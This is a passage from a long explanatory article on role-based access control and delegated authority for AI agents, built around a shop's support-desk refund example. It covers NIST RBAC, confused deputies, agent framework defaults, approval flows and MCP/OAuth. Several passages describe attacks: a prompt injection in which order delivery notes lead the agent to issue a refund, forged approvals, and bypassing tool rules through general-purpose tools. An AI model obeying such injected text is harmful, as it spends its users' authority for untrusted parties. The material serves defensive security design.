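# Role-based access control and delegated authority for AI agents: what frameworks, protocols and paid products provide

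## What is role-based access control, and why do agents complicate it?

Access control determines which people and programs may perform which operations on which resources. In role-based access control (RBAC), one of its standard forms, an administrator attaches permissions to roles such as clerk or manager, then gives each employee the roles that fit their job. The model goes back to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST dates the consolidated version to 2000 and its adoption as an American industry standard, INCITS 359, to 2004.

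AI agents add a new kind of actor to this arrangement. An agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that look up records, send messages or move money. It usually acts for a particular person. Checking that the person had the right to have the action done is a matter of access control, and most of the terms for describing such checks are decades older than language models.

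### Identity and permission

Authentication confirms, for example with a password or signed credential, that a request comes from the person or program it names. Authorisation decides whether to permit what the request asks for. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the two, but agents make them easy to confuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can present a valid credential and still lack the authority for its request.

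Security writers call the holder of authority a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and hence the unit of accountability. A person, an organisation, a service or an agent can be a principal.

### The NIST model

From here on, the example is a shop's customer-support desk. Its AI agent has three tools: one reads orders, one issues refunds and one sends emails. Clerks may read orders and send emails. Managers may also issue refunds.

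Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, built their model from a few sets: users, roles, operations (such as read or refund) and objects (such as an order or a payment). A permission is approval to perform an operation on an object, so for checking purposes it is a pair, (operation, object). Two relations tie the sets together:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, lists which users have which roles.
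- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, lists which permissions belong to which roles.

Both relations are many-to-many. A user can have several roles and a role can have several users, and roles and permissions are related in the same way. No entry connects a user directly to a permission, which reduces administrative work. When a clerk becomes a manager, the administrator swaps one role for another in UA and doesn't have to change any role's permissions.

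People do not need all their roles all the time, so the model adds sessions. Each session belongs to exactly one user, who activates some subset of the roles that UA gives them. The access rule, which the standard calls CheckAccess, then reads:

CheckAccess(session, operation, object) is true if and only if at least one role active in the session has the permission (operation, object) in PA.

In a clerk's session the active role is clerk. PA contains no entry that joins clerk to refunds, so the function returns false. In a manager's session it returns true. The answer depends entirely on whose session the system looks up, which the first argument identifies.

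In 2001, Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user as a human being. They noted that the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", but left these out for simplicity. The model therefore has no obvious place for an agent that acts for a clerk, because a session has only one user, and the agent and the clerk are two principals.

The standard adds two optional features to this core, role hierarchies and separation of duty. In a role hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. The shop could make manager senior to clerk and list only the refund permission under manager. Separation of duty stops one person from combining powers that together make fraud easier. Static separation limits which roles a user can be assigned, so that, for instance, nobody can be both billing clerk and accounts receivable clerk. Dynamic separation limits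 which roles a user can have active at the same time. In the standard's example, a supervisor who also works a till must close the cash drawer before activating the supervisor role, which approves corrections to that drawer.

### When a role is too coarse

Suppose the shop wants managers to refund only orders from their own region, under a certain amount, during working hours. With roles alone, the shop would need a separate role for each combination of conditions, a problem Hu and colleagues call "role explosion". Attribute-based access control (ABAC) avoids this by evaluating a rule when each request is made. The rule can refer to attributes of the requester, the object and the operation, and to conditions such as the time of day. RBAC can be seen as more or less a special case of ABAC in which the role is the only attribute used.

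Relationship-based access control grants permissions based on connections between people and things. Fong, in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, credits the term to Gates and traces the approach to social networks, where permission to see a photograph depends on who is friends with whom. Google generalised the pattern in Zanzibar, the system behind permissions in Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019, *Zanzibar*). Each check takes the form "does user U have relation R to object O?" A relation may be owner, editor or viewer, and a rule can make every editor a viewer as well. At the time of the paper, the system held more than two trillion access lists and answered millions of checks a second. For the support desk, the same kind of check could restrict a clerk to orders from customers in that clerk's care, which a clerk role alone cannot do.

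These models differ in how they reach a yes or a no. All of them need to know who is asking.

### The refund that goes through

The support agent runs on a service account, an identity that belongs to the software and that every user of the agent shares. Whoever set up the account gave it all three permissions, because the agent has to serve managers too. When a clerk asks for a refund on an order, the model produces a call to the refund tool, and the agent software sends the request to the payment system with the service account's credential. The payment system looks up the service account, finds the refund permission and issues the refund.

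Authentication succeeded both when the clerk logged in and when the service account connected. The payment system also ran its authorisation check correctly, computing CheckAccess for the service account's session, which is true. But the shop's policy depended on CheckAccess for the clerk's session, which is false, and the software never computed it.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics on language use in a directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which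 was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records with debugging text.

Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one arrived. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone else later granted the licence. Hardy concluded that the underlying fault was that the compiler had two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two, but some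 applications soon needed more than two hats.

The refund has the same structure but is worse in one respect. Hardy's compiler ran with its user's authority as well as its own, while the support agent has only the service account's. Nothing in the request shows what the clerk is authorized to do, so the agent cannot act under the clerk's authority instead.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a named object. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not give the compiler one. Because each ticket both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, the compiler could no longer follow one party's instruction to write to a file using another party's authority.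 In the shop, a manager could give the agent a ticket to refund one order, but a clerk could not. The access tokens that web services use today, with labels called scopes, serve a related purpose. Researchers disputed for years whether capabilities differ from access lists. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks for programs.

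### Where the check belongs

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection, and two of them apply directly to the refund. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The service account violates this whenever a clerk is at the keyboard. Complete mediation holds that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder added that this implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. The shop's payment system does check each refund, but it fails this requirement because it identifies only the service account.

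They also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because authority can change after the check. A support agent that looks up a manager's role in the morning and relies on it all day will keep issuing refunds even if the shop demotes the manager at noon.

Hu and colleagues distinguish the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which acts on that decision. In the shop, the decision point could be a service that holds the role tables and approves or denies refund requests. The enforcement point is the code that a refund request has to pass through, and it blocks the request if it is denied. Good rules in the decision point don't help if a tool call can reach the payment system without passing through an enforcement point. They also don't help if the enforcement point sends the decision point the wrong name,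 which is how the clerk got the refund.

### Three controls under one name

Products for building agents often advertise role-based access control, and the phrase can refer to any of three things.

| Control | What it limits | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Platform access | What staff may view, edit, run or deploy on the platform that hosts the agent | Clerks may run the agent; only an administrator may change it |
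| Agent permissions | What the agent's own identity can reach, whoever is using it | The service account can read orders, issue refunds and send email |
| Delegated authority | What the agent may do on behalf of a particular user, for a particular task | No limit exists, so a clerk obtains a manager's refund |

A product can do the first of these well and lack the others completely. For example, the shop's agent platform might have carefully designed roles for viewers, operators and administrators, with single sign-on and a log of every change. The clerk is an operator, and operators may run the agent, so every platform check passes. The refund goes through because no platform role controls refunds.

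Some research also controls only who can reach the agent. *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) proposes RBAC for agents on an industrial platform called MYWAI. Users log in with two-step authentication, an engine retrieves their role, and an access layer checks each request against that role before passing it to an agent. Each user has exactly one role, although the NIST model requires that users can hold several. The paper presents the design as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads and then follows. The design should keep unauthorised people from typing hostile instructions into the agent, but it offers little protection against hostile text in a document that the agent later opens for an authorised user.

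Tightening the agent's own permissions helps more, but it cannot solve the problem if all users share one service account. If the shop removes the refund permission from that account, neither clerks nor managers can issue refunds through the agent. To be safe, the account must hold only the permissions that every user has, but to be fully useful, it must hold every permission that any user has. It can meet both conditions only if all users have identical permissions, in which case the shop doesn't need roles. The shop can either set up a separate agent and account for each role or make each access decision depend on the user behind the request, which means controlling delegated authority.

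### What agents add

Ordinary web applications can be confused deputies too, and many run on a single powerful database account. They usually avoid trouble because a developer decides in advance which operations exist and which button triggers each one. The developer can then put a role check in the code behind the refund page, for example. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that agents differ because they compose the sequence of operations while running, from text that mixes instructions with whatever they have just read. Conventional distributed systems fix that sequence in code and keep it separate from untrusted data.

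As a result, nobody knows at the outset which permissions a task will need. A clerk may ask the agent to resolve a complaint without mentioning a refund, and the agent may decide to email an apology, send a replacement or issue a refund, depending on what it finds in the order. Permission for one of these actions does not cover the others. This makes least privilege hard to apply, because the smallest set of privileges for the job is undefined until the agent has chosen how to do it. The easy response is to grant everything in advance through a service account.

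The number of operations available to agents is also growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. They observe that a single tool call can involve four separate parties that often coincide in older software: the one that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. An access check based on only two of them can easily give the wrong result.

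Permissions that are each valid can be harmful in combination. If the clerk role allows reading orders and sending email, an agent with that role can email a customer's order history to a stranger and pass both checks. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Timing also causes problems, because a queued message can go out after someone withdraws approval for it, and an agent that never receives confirmation of a refund may issue it twice.

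The hardest problem is that the content an agent reads can change what it does. Suppose a manager asks the agent to summarise an order, and the customer has written in the delivery notes that the assistant should refund the order in full. The agent reads the notes and calls the refund tool. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a bypass of authorisation, a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. The agent needs permission to read the order record, but the text in that record should not authorise anything. Zhou and Zhang similarly hold that what an agent reads may inform its decisions but does not gain the power to grant permission by being in the agent's context.

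A role check on the user would not have protected the shop in this case. If the enforcement point had taken the steps missing from the clerk's refund, identifying the human behind the request and looking up the right role, it would have found a manager, and managers may issue refunds. But the manager had asked for a summary. Delegated authority therefore has to be narrower than the user's own permissions. Zhou and Zhang call this a task grant, a part of the user's authority that passes to the agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. A grant to summarise an order would not have included the refund tool.

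## Do open-source agent frameworks check a user's role before a tool runs?

Open-source agent frameworks generally don't check a user's role before a tool runs, unless the developer writes the check. An agent framework is a code library that sends the user's message to a model, runs the functions the model calls and returns the results to the model. Dev Leader's *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) explains that Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, runs tool calls automatically by default. Vercel's AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for building AI applications, also by default runs a tool that comes with its own code when the model calls it, according to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*.

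A support desk built on either framework with default settings would issue the clerk's refund even without a bug. Neither framework represents clerks or managers, so there is no role to check.

### CrewAI's roles are prompt text

CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, does have a field called "role". Developers write each agent's role, goal and backstory in ordinary language, and the framework inserts them into the prompt through template variables when the agent runs. CrewAI warns that setting these fields also makes the framework add default instructions about formatting and behaviour that developers may not know about.

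This prompt role describes the agent, whereas an RBAC role in the NIST model is assigned to a principal and carries permissions. Suppose the shop changes its agent's role from "refund manager" to "trainee clerk". The new prompt may lead the model to attempt fewer refunds. But the developer attaches tools through a separate setting, so the agent still has the refund tool, and the service account behind it still has the refund permission. Text in a customer's delivery notes could also cause the model to stop acting like a trainee. The labels "manager" and "clerk" in a CrewAI configuration therefore don't show that the system has role-based access control.

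### Where the user's identity comes from

The other frameworks let the application attach its own data about the user to a run. AI SDK calls this data the runtime context, and its documentation has the closest example to a role check in any of these libraries. In it, a payment tool has an approval function that receives the amount, the recipient and the runtime context. The function denies the call unless the role in that context is "admin". It requires human approval for admin payments over 1,000 and lets smaller ones run without it. The shop could adapt this function to its refund tool so that the clerk's call is denied.

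The SDK cannot verify where the role value came from, though. The check is sound if the server reads the role from a verified login session, but if the server copies it from a field in the browser's request, a clerk can pass the check by sending "admin".

Microsoft Agent Framework supports a similar arrangement through middleware, code that runs before and after each step of the loop. Ravi Chaganti's *Middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework* recommends setting identifiers for the user and tenant (one customer organisation on a shared system) in middleware and reading them inside the tool, so that they never enter the prompt. Otherwise the model might make up an identifier. OpenAI's Agents SDK likewise passes a context object supplied by the application to its guardrails and approval rules.

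| Framework | Version or date | User identity | Role object | Control on a tool call | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 1.15.19 | Not part of the agent's definition | "Role" is prompt text | The developer chooses each agent's tools | The agent can call the tools it has |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Documentation, December 2026 | Whatever the application puts in the context | None | Tool guardrails and approval pauses | The tool runs |
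| Microsoft Agent Framework | Documentation, December 2026 | Whatever the application sets in middleware | None | Function middleware and approval pauses | The tool runs |
| Vercel AI SDK | Documentation, December 2026 | Whatever the application puts in the runtime context | None; a rule can test a role value | Approval function or external policy | The tool runs |
| Agno | Documentation, December 2026 | A user ID on each run | Roles that limit who may run which agent | User confirmation or a designated approver | The tool runs |

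Other widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit and LlamaIndex, may differ in the details. For example, LangGraph's server lets developers write their own authorisation handlers.

Agno is the only framework in the table with real roles, but they mostly control platform access. Its server component, AgentOS, checks the scopes on a caller's token if the operator switches authorisation on. According to Agno's *Authorization*, this governs who can access and run agents, teams and workflows. A scope can be as narrow as permission to run one named agent, according to Agno's reference for scopes and managed roles. Such a scope would keep the shop's warehouse staff away from the support agent, but a clerk allowed to run that agent could still have it do anything it can do. AgentOS also offers simpler authentication with a shared key, but Agno warns that all endpoints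 are public if the operator configures no key.

### Guardrails, filters and hooks

Most guardrails inspect content rather than check whether the user is authorised to take an action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent with an input guardrail against maths homework. Before the main model starts, a second agent reads the user's message and judges whether it asks for help with homework. If it does, the SDK stops the run. The check depends on the message's content, so the result would be the same for a clerk and a manager.

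In the OpenAI SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Suppose the shop has one agent that sorts complaints and passes some of them to a second agent that can issue refunds. An input guardrail on the refund agent would never run, because that agent is not first. An input guardrail on the sorting agent would check the clerk's opening message, which may not mention a refund. An output guardrail would check the closing reply, after the refund has been issued. Only a tool guardrail, which the developer attaches to the refund function itself, can check the refund before it is issued. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

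Hooks are functions that the framework calls at fixed points in a run. Agno uses hooks that run before the model to mask personal data or detect prompt injection, and hooks that run after it to write audit logs. The audit log would record the clerk's refund only after it went through. Function middleware in Microsoft's framework is better suited to checking roles, because it intercepts each tool call and can control whether it runs. This makes it an enforcement point, as described in the previous section, but the developer still has to supply the logic that decides whether to allow the call.

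A tool filter works earlier, by deciding which tools the model receives. *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, a separate AI SDK guide, shows how to connect the toolkit to Open Policy Agent, an engine that evaluates access rules kept outside the application's code. One component queries the engine for the tools allowed in the current run and removes the rest before the model receives the list. In a clerk's session, the model would receive only the tools for reading orders and sending emails. But a filter on tool names can't express a refund limit, because the amount is unknown until the model makes the call.

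The same package therefore consults the policy again before every tool call. A rule can use the tool's name and arguments, the application's context and the history of the run. It could, for example, require a person's approval once the agent has made a certain number of changes. If the policy engine fails, the package blocks the call by default, but if the engine works and no rule matches, the SDK runs the tool unless the policy includes a line that denies by default. For tools that an agent discovers at run time, where nobody can write rules in advance, the package includes a wrapper that sends unmatched calls to a human instead.

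These checks run only when the model calls a tool directly, and general-purpose tools can get around them. A rule against publishing code has no effect if the model can run the publishing command through a command-line tool. The shop would have the same problem if it blocked the refund tool but left the agent a tool for sending arbitrary web requests, which could reach the payment system. AI SDK recommends that developers parse such requests, apply the same rule to them, and deny any they cannot interpret. It also notes that an approved tool can still do more than its input describes, and recommends an isolated sandbox for untrusted execution.

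### An approval is not a role check

Approval pauses are the most visible control in these frameworks. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents the full cycle for its SDK:

1. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or when a function of the developer's choosing returns true.
2. When the model calls that tool, the SDK looks for an existing decision. If it finds none, it records a pending approval and leaves the tool alone.
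3. At the end of the turn the run pauses. The application receives a list of pending calls, which the SDK calls interruptions, and a state object that it can save to a file or database.
4. The application calls "approve" or "reject" for each pending item.
5. The application passes the state back, and the SDK continues from the point where it stopped. Approved tools run. For a rejected call, the model receives a message in place of the result.

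The cycle also covers agents nested inside other agents, whose requests appear in the outer run's list.

Now suppose the shop marks its refund tool as needing approval. When a clerk asks for a refund, the run pauses and the chat window shows an "Approve" button to whoever is using it, in this case the clerk. The clerk has no authority to approve refunds but presses the button anyway, the application calls "approve", and the refund goes through.

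OpenAI's SDK has no way to check who approved a tool call, because the "approve" call takes only the pending item and a few options, none of which identifies the approver. One of OpenAI's sample programs approves every pending item without asking anyone. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it shows that an approval means only that some part of the application called a function. Microsoft's version has the same gap. In *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the application turns a yes or no into a response object and sends it back in a new user message.

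An option to approve a tool for the rest of the run increases the risk. A manager who uses it to approve a £10 refund also approves every later refund in that run, whatever the amount. Saving a run stores the application's context with it. If that context includes the user's role and the run waits overnight, it can resume with a role that the shop has since withdrawn. OpenAI's SDK lets the application supply a fresh context when the run resumes, which avoids the problem if the developer remembers to do so.

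Web applications must also verify that an approval is genuine. In AI SDK's standard chat setup, the server doesn't store the conversation between requests but rebuilds it from what the browser sends. According to AI SDK, a client can therefore forge an approval for a call that no human ever saw. The server checks the tool's input and applies the approval policy again, so a rule that denies non-admins still holds. But if the policy only requires a human decision, a forged approval can pass.

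Developers can close this hole with an experimental setting that makes the server sign each approval request. The signature covers the tool's name and the call's identifier and exact arguments, and the server rejects any approval without a valid signature. This proves that the server requested approval for that call, but not who gave it, so the clerk can still approve the call by clicking "Approve".

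The shop still needs approvals as well as role checks, because they address different failures. If hidden text in an order triggers a refund during a manager's session, a role check would allow it, but an approval pause would let the manager see a refund that nobody requested. The clerk's refund is exactly what the clerk wanted, so only a role check can stop it.

An approval can serve as a role check only if the application verifies the approver. Ably's *Guide*, a tutorial from a messaging company on adding approvals to AI SDK, shows one way to do this. Application code publishes the request to a channel, waits for a response, reads the approver's role from claims in that person's signed token, and runs the tool only if the role is high enough.

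Agno goes further than the others by separating confirmation by the user from approval by a designated person with the right role. Its example is a large refund, which the person requesting it should not approve. A tool marked as needing this approval does not run until someone in the approver group signs off, and the audit trail records who did. A developer can require both confirmation and approval for the same tool. Agno says most frameworks lack this tier, and the approval calls in OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks support that claim. The developer still has to mark the tool, because Agno's first tier is "no approval", in which the agent runs without asking anyone.

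### What OpenClaw and its relatives check

Many people run a ready-made agent instead of using a framework. One such agent is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. According to *Case Study* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, OpenClaw was released in November 2025 and its use has grown explosively since then.

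Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited OpenClaw and three related runtimes in *SUDOBENCH*. A runtime is the program that hosts an agent, assembles its prompts and runs its tools. They traced how a fixed version of each runtime's code from late April 2026 builds the prompt, and noted which facts about the sender reach the model. They looked for a stable identifier, such as an account email or an internal user ID, that refers to the same person across sessions. A display name did not count.

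| Runtime | Stable user ID | What the model receives | Checks on the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No | Message text only | Reserves some tools for the owner |
| NemoClaw | No | Message text only | Admits messages only from listed chats |
| SecLawAI | No | Message text, chat ID and first name | None found |
| IronClaw | Yes | Message text only | Checks tenant and ownership |

OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the agent's owner, but only uses the result to withhold owner-only tools. It loads the same files about its user and its own memory regardless of who is writing. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and adds a list of permitted chats. SecLawAI puts the sender's Telegram first name in front of each message, which doesn't prove identity because anyone can change their name in the app. IronClaw keeps a user ID and uses it to separate tenants, but doesn't include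 it when passing messages to the model.

Chaganti recommends keeping the user's identity from the model, provided that code outside the model uses it to make the authorisation decision. In all four runtimes, however, Siu and colleagues found nothing outside the model that checks a tool call against the user's permissions or takes account of who wrote the text behind the call. Once a message gets in, the model makes every authorisation decision, except those about owner-only tools, without being given the user's identity.

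In OpenClaw's case this is deliberate. Its security policy, as the audit quotes it, assumes "a personal assistant (one trusted operator)", and the maintainers closed a report of the behaviour as not planned. OpenClaw's later, more detailed *Security trust model* supports a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and rules out sharing one agent among people who do not. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. The project has named roles for operators, but describes them as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation between users.

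If only the owner can talk to an assistant, it doesn't need a role check, because every genuine request carries the same authority. OpenClaw focuses on controlling who can reach the assistant. By default, most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Once a sender is admitted, the assistant can by default run commands on its host machine without asking for approval, which the project says is intentional.

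The reasoning fails once people share the agent. OpenClaw warns that in a shared Slack workspace, any allowed sender can trigger tool calls and potentially extract sensitive files. Yet IMDA lists monitoring and answering customer enquiries among the workflows the software can support, and customers can't be assumed to trust one another. For users who do not trust one another, OpenClaw recommends separate installations, ideally on separate machines. At the support desk, clerks would use an installation with no refund credentials, and managers would use another. That would work, but it would require running a copy for every role.

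The audit lists only the owner-only tools under OpenClaw's sender checks, which may be incomplete or out of date. OpenClaw now documents a setting called toolsBySender, which restricts the available tools according to who sent the current message. The chat channel's software supplies the sender's identity, so a clerk could not pass as a manager by claiming to be one in a message. With this setting, the shop could block each clerk's account ID from using the refund tool.

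OpenClaw's setting checks tools per user and provides a limited form of delegated authority. It still falls short of RBAC because the operator lists individual senders instead of roles. The documented rule controls which tools a sender can use, but the documentation doesn't show a way to limit which orders the sender may refund. An entry can match on a display name, which is as weak an identifier as SecLawAI's first names. According to OpenClaw, the setting also does not authenticate other content in the prompt, so an instruction hidden in an order would still run with the sender's tools.

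### Platforms whose roles reach the tool

Infosys Agentic Foundry, a platform from the Indian IT company for building and running agents, is the clearest counterexample. Infosys' *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes Admin, Developer and User roles within each department, and a SuperAdmin above all departments. A person holds one role per department. An administrator can grant each role separate permissions to read, add, update, delete and execute tools, agents, workflows and MCP servers. The guide does not state the platform's licence, so it shows that the design is feasible, but not whether an open-source product has it.

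Much of this concerns access to the platform. The permission to execute tools probably covers running a tool directly from the platform's screens, not the tool calls an agent makes. The default User role can execute agents but not tools, so if the permission also applied to an agent's calls, ordinary users could only run agents without tools.

Role checks on the agent's tool calls use a separate mechanism. The author of a tool can add a one-line marker, called a decorator, to its code. One decorator restricts the tool to users with certain roles. Another checks a particular argument against a list of values that an administrator has assigned to the user. In the guide's example, a function that looks up an employee's salary runs only if the user has access to that employee's ID. When the tool runs, the platform, rather than the model, supplies the user's ID, role, department and permitted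 values.

The clerk's refund lacked this check. Because the second decorator checks data, it could also restrict managers to their own region without a separate role for each region. However, the tool's author has to remember to add the decorator, and the guide mentions no rule that blocks a tool without one.

The roles also fit the shop poorly. Admin, Developer and User describe what people do on an agent platform, and the guide lists no other roles to add to a department. To let managers issue refunds by role, the shop might restrict the tool to Developers and make every manager a Developer. By default, that would also let managers edit and delete tools, including the refund tool and its check. An administrator could remove those permissions from the Developer role, but actual developers would lose them too and need to work elsewhere. The decorator based on assigned values is the better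 choice here because it does not depend on platform roles.

Solace's *Enabling Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* lists two separate controls in Agent Mesh, a system for connecting agents. One limits which agents an identity may invoke, and the other limits which tools it may run. The agent control applies to direct requests, delegation between agents and scheduled work. Solace warns that the two controls take effect under different conditions, so an administrator who sees one working should not assume that the other is on.

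CAIPE, a platform from the cloud engineering community CNOE, combines an identity server with OpenFGA, an engine that checks permissions based on relationships. CNOE's *Roles vs Scopes* compares the platform to an office building where each door requires a badge showing what a person is qualified to do and a name tag showing which team they currently represent. CNOE also documents how the platform links Slack users to their accounts and exchanges tokens on their behalf.

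These counterexamples are all platforms that people log in to, while CrewAI and the SDKs are libraries used inside an application that handles the login. This explains most of the difference in role checks.

### Should the application do it?

The shop example also illustrates the best argument for the frameworks' approach of leaving role checks to the tool's own code. The shop already has a login system, a table of managers and a record of which orders belong to which region. A framework with its own role table would need a copy of this data, and the two would disagree as soon as someone updated only one. Every refund also has to pass through the refund function, whichever agent or handoff produced the call, so a role check there comes closer to complete mediation, in which every access is checked, than a check in the agent loop could.

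The argument depends on the framework passing a verified identity from the login to the tool without involving the model, which AI SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework can both do. It also depends on developers putting the check in the function, because the frameworks' hooks have gaps. For example, AI SDK's approval rules do not apply to tools that run on the model provider's servers, and developers cannot set them on a subagent's tools.

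The argument does not work for OpenClaw and its relatives, because they are the application and have no outer layer to leave the decision to. Their design is defensible only if all their users trust one another, and someone has to make sure that they do.

The application knows its users' roles, which is a good reason for it to decide who may run a tool. Even for libraries, though, this doesn't justify running the tool when the application has made no decision. A missing role check causes no error, so the agent works in testing, refunds succeed, and the logs show nothing unusual. A framework could refuse to run any tool that changes data or spends money until the developer has declared who may use it, and it could do this without knowing what each role means. AI SDK already does something close to this when it sends unmatched calls from newly discovered tools to a human. Tools that developers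 write themselves still run by default when no one has declared who may use them.

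## What do MCP and agent-to-agent protocols authorise?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how an agent application obtains and presents a credential for a tool server. It leaves whoever runs the server to decide which users may call which tools. An MCP tool often runs on a different machine from the agent, sometimes under another company's control. In the frameworks, a refund function could read the clerk's role from a context object in the same program, but over MCP, any information the function uses about the clerk has to arrive with the request.

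Suppose the shop moves its three tools to an MCP server. An MCP client in the support application connects to the server, fetches the list of tools and sends each tool call as a message. If the server uses authorisation, the client includes an access token in every message. MCP takes its rules for tokens from OAuth, the standard that lets you give an app access to your calendar, for example.

### OAuth's four parties

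OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. Short labels called scopes, such as "orders:read" or "refunds:write", define the limits. The application asks for scopes, the person agrees, and the application receives a token limited to those scopes.

| OAuth party | What it does | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Agrees to the access | The clerk or manager |
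| Client | Requests a token and uses it | The support application |
| Authorisation server | Logs the person in, asks for consent and issues tokens | The shop's login service |
| Resource server | Accepts tokens and carries out requests | The shop's MCP server |

The Model Context Protocol specification lists the client and the two servers under the heading "Roles". These roles are parties to an exchange, not job roles such as clerk or manager, so a product can implement all of them without having any RBAC roles.

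The term "resource owner" also fits the shop badly. Someone who shares a calendar usually owns it, so their consent is enough. A clerk doesn't own the shop's money, so their consent to a refund is valid only if the shop has given clerks that permission.

### From the first request to a token

In the revision dated 28 July 2026, which is the current one, a connection to a protected server goes as follows:

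1. The client sends a request without a token. The server replies with HTTP status 401, meaning that it needs authorisation, and gives the address of a file describing the server. The reply should also name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client downloads the file, which names one or more authorisation servers. It picks one and downloads that server's own description to find out where to send the user.
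3. The client obtains a client ID, which identifies the application and not the user. The shop can register the application in advance, or the application can publish a description of itself and use the web address as its ID. An older method, Dynamic Client Registration, creates an ID on request.
4. The client opens the authorisation server's login page in the user's browser. Its request names the scopes and the MCP server, and includes a value derived from a one-time secret. The clerk logs in and agrees to the access.
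5. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code back through the browser. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Someone who intercepts the code alone cannot redeem it.
6. The client sends the token with every request from then on, and the server validates it each time.

The client should request only the scopes it needs, but if the 401 reply doesn't name any, under the specification it should request every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to cover only basic functions. If the shop's developer adds "refunds:write" to it for completeness and leaves the scopes out of the 401 reply, the client will request permission to issue refunds at the start of every session.

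The token works at only one server. The client must name the intended MCP server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. Without this rule, a malicious weather server that the staff also use could collect their tokens and replay them at the shop's server.

An MCP server must not pass the client's token on to other services either, so the shop's MCP server needs a different credential for the payment system. Some servers run a second OAuth exchange to get one. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server for the note-taking service Notion that obtains a Notion token so that it can act for the user there. If the shop's server uses a shared service account instead, the payment system cannot distinguish a clerk's request from a manager's. The MCP server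 is then the last point where the user's identity is available, so the role check has to happen there or earlier.

### Asking for more

A token that covered earlier requests may lack the scopes for a later one. In that case, the server should reply with HTTP status 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the scopes that the operation requires. A client acting for a user should then send the user back to the authorisation server for a token with those scopes and retry the request, giving up after a few attempts. The specification calls this process step-up authorisation.

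Step-up authorisation lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. This partly solves the problem of not knowing at the outset which permissions a task will require. The support agent can begin with "orders:read" and request "refunds:write" only if it decides the complaint warrants a refund.

The client then tends to keep the authority it has gained. When it steps up, it requests the newly required scopes together with all those it requested before, because otherwise it could lose access it needs for other operations. The flow has no step that removes a scope when the task that needed it is over. The token can therefore grow over a working day to cover everything the user did with the agent, whereas attenuation would narrow it.

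### The clerk's refund over MCP

If the shop's server checks only that the token is valid, the clerk gets the refund, because the clerk logged in properly and the token is genuine and names the right server. The refund tool has authentication but no authorisation.

Suppose the developer adds a rule that the refund tool requires "refunds:write". The clerk's token has only "orders:read", so the server returns a 403. The client starts step-up authorisation, and the browser prompts the clerk to let the support application issue refunds. If the clerk clicks "Allow" and the authorisation server grants any scope that a logged-in user accepts, the client retries with the new token and the refund goes through. This is the same failure as with the approval button in the previous section, where the clerk approved their own request.

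The server-side rule that stops the clerk has three conditions. The server issues a refund on an order if and only if:

- the token is valid and names this server,
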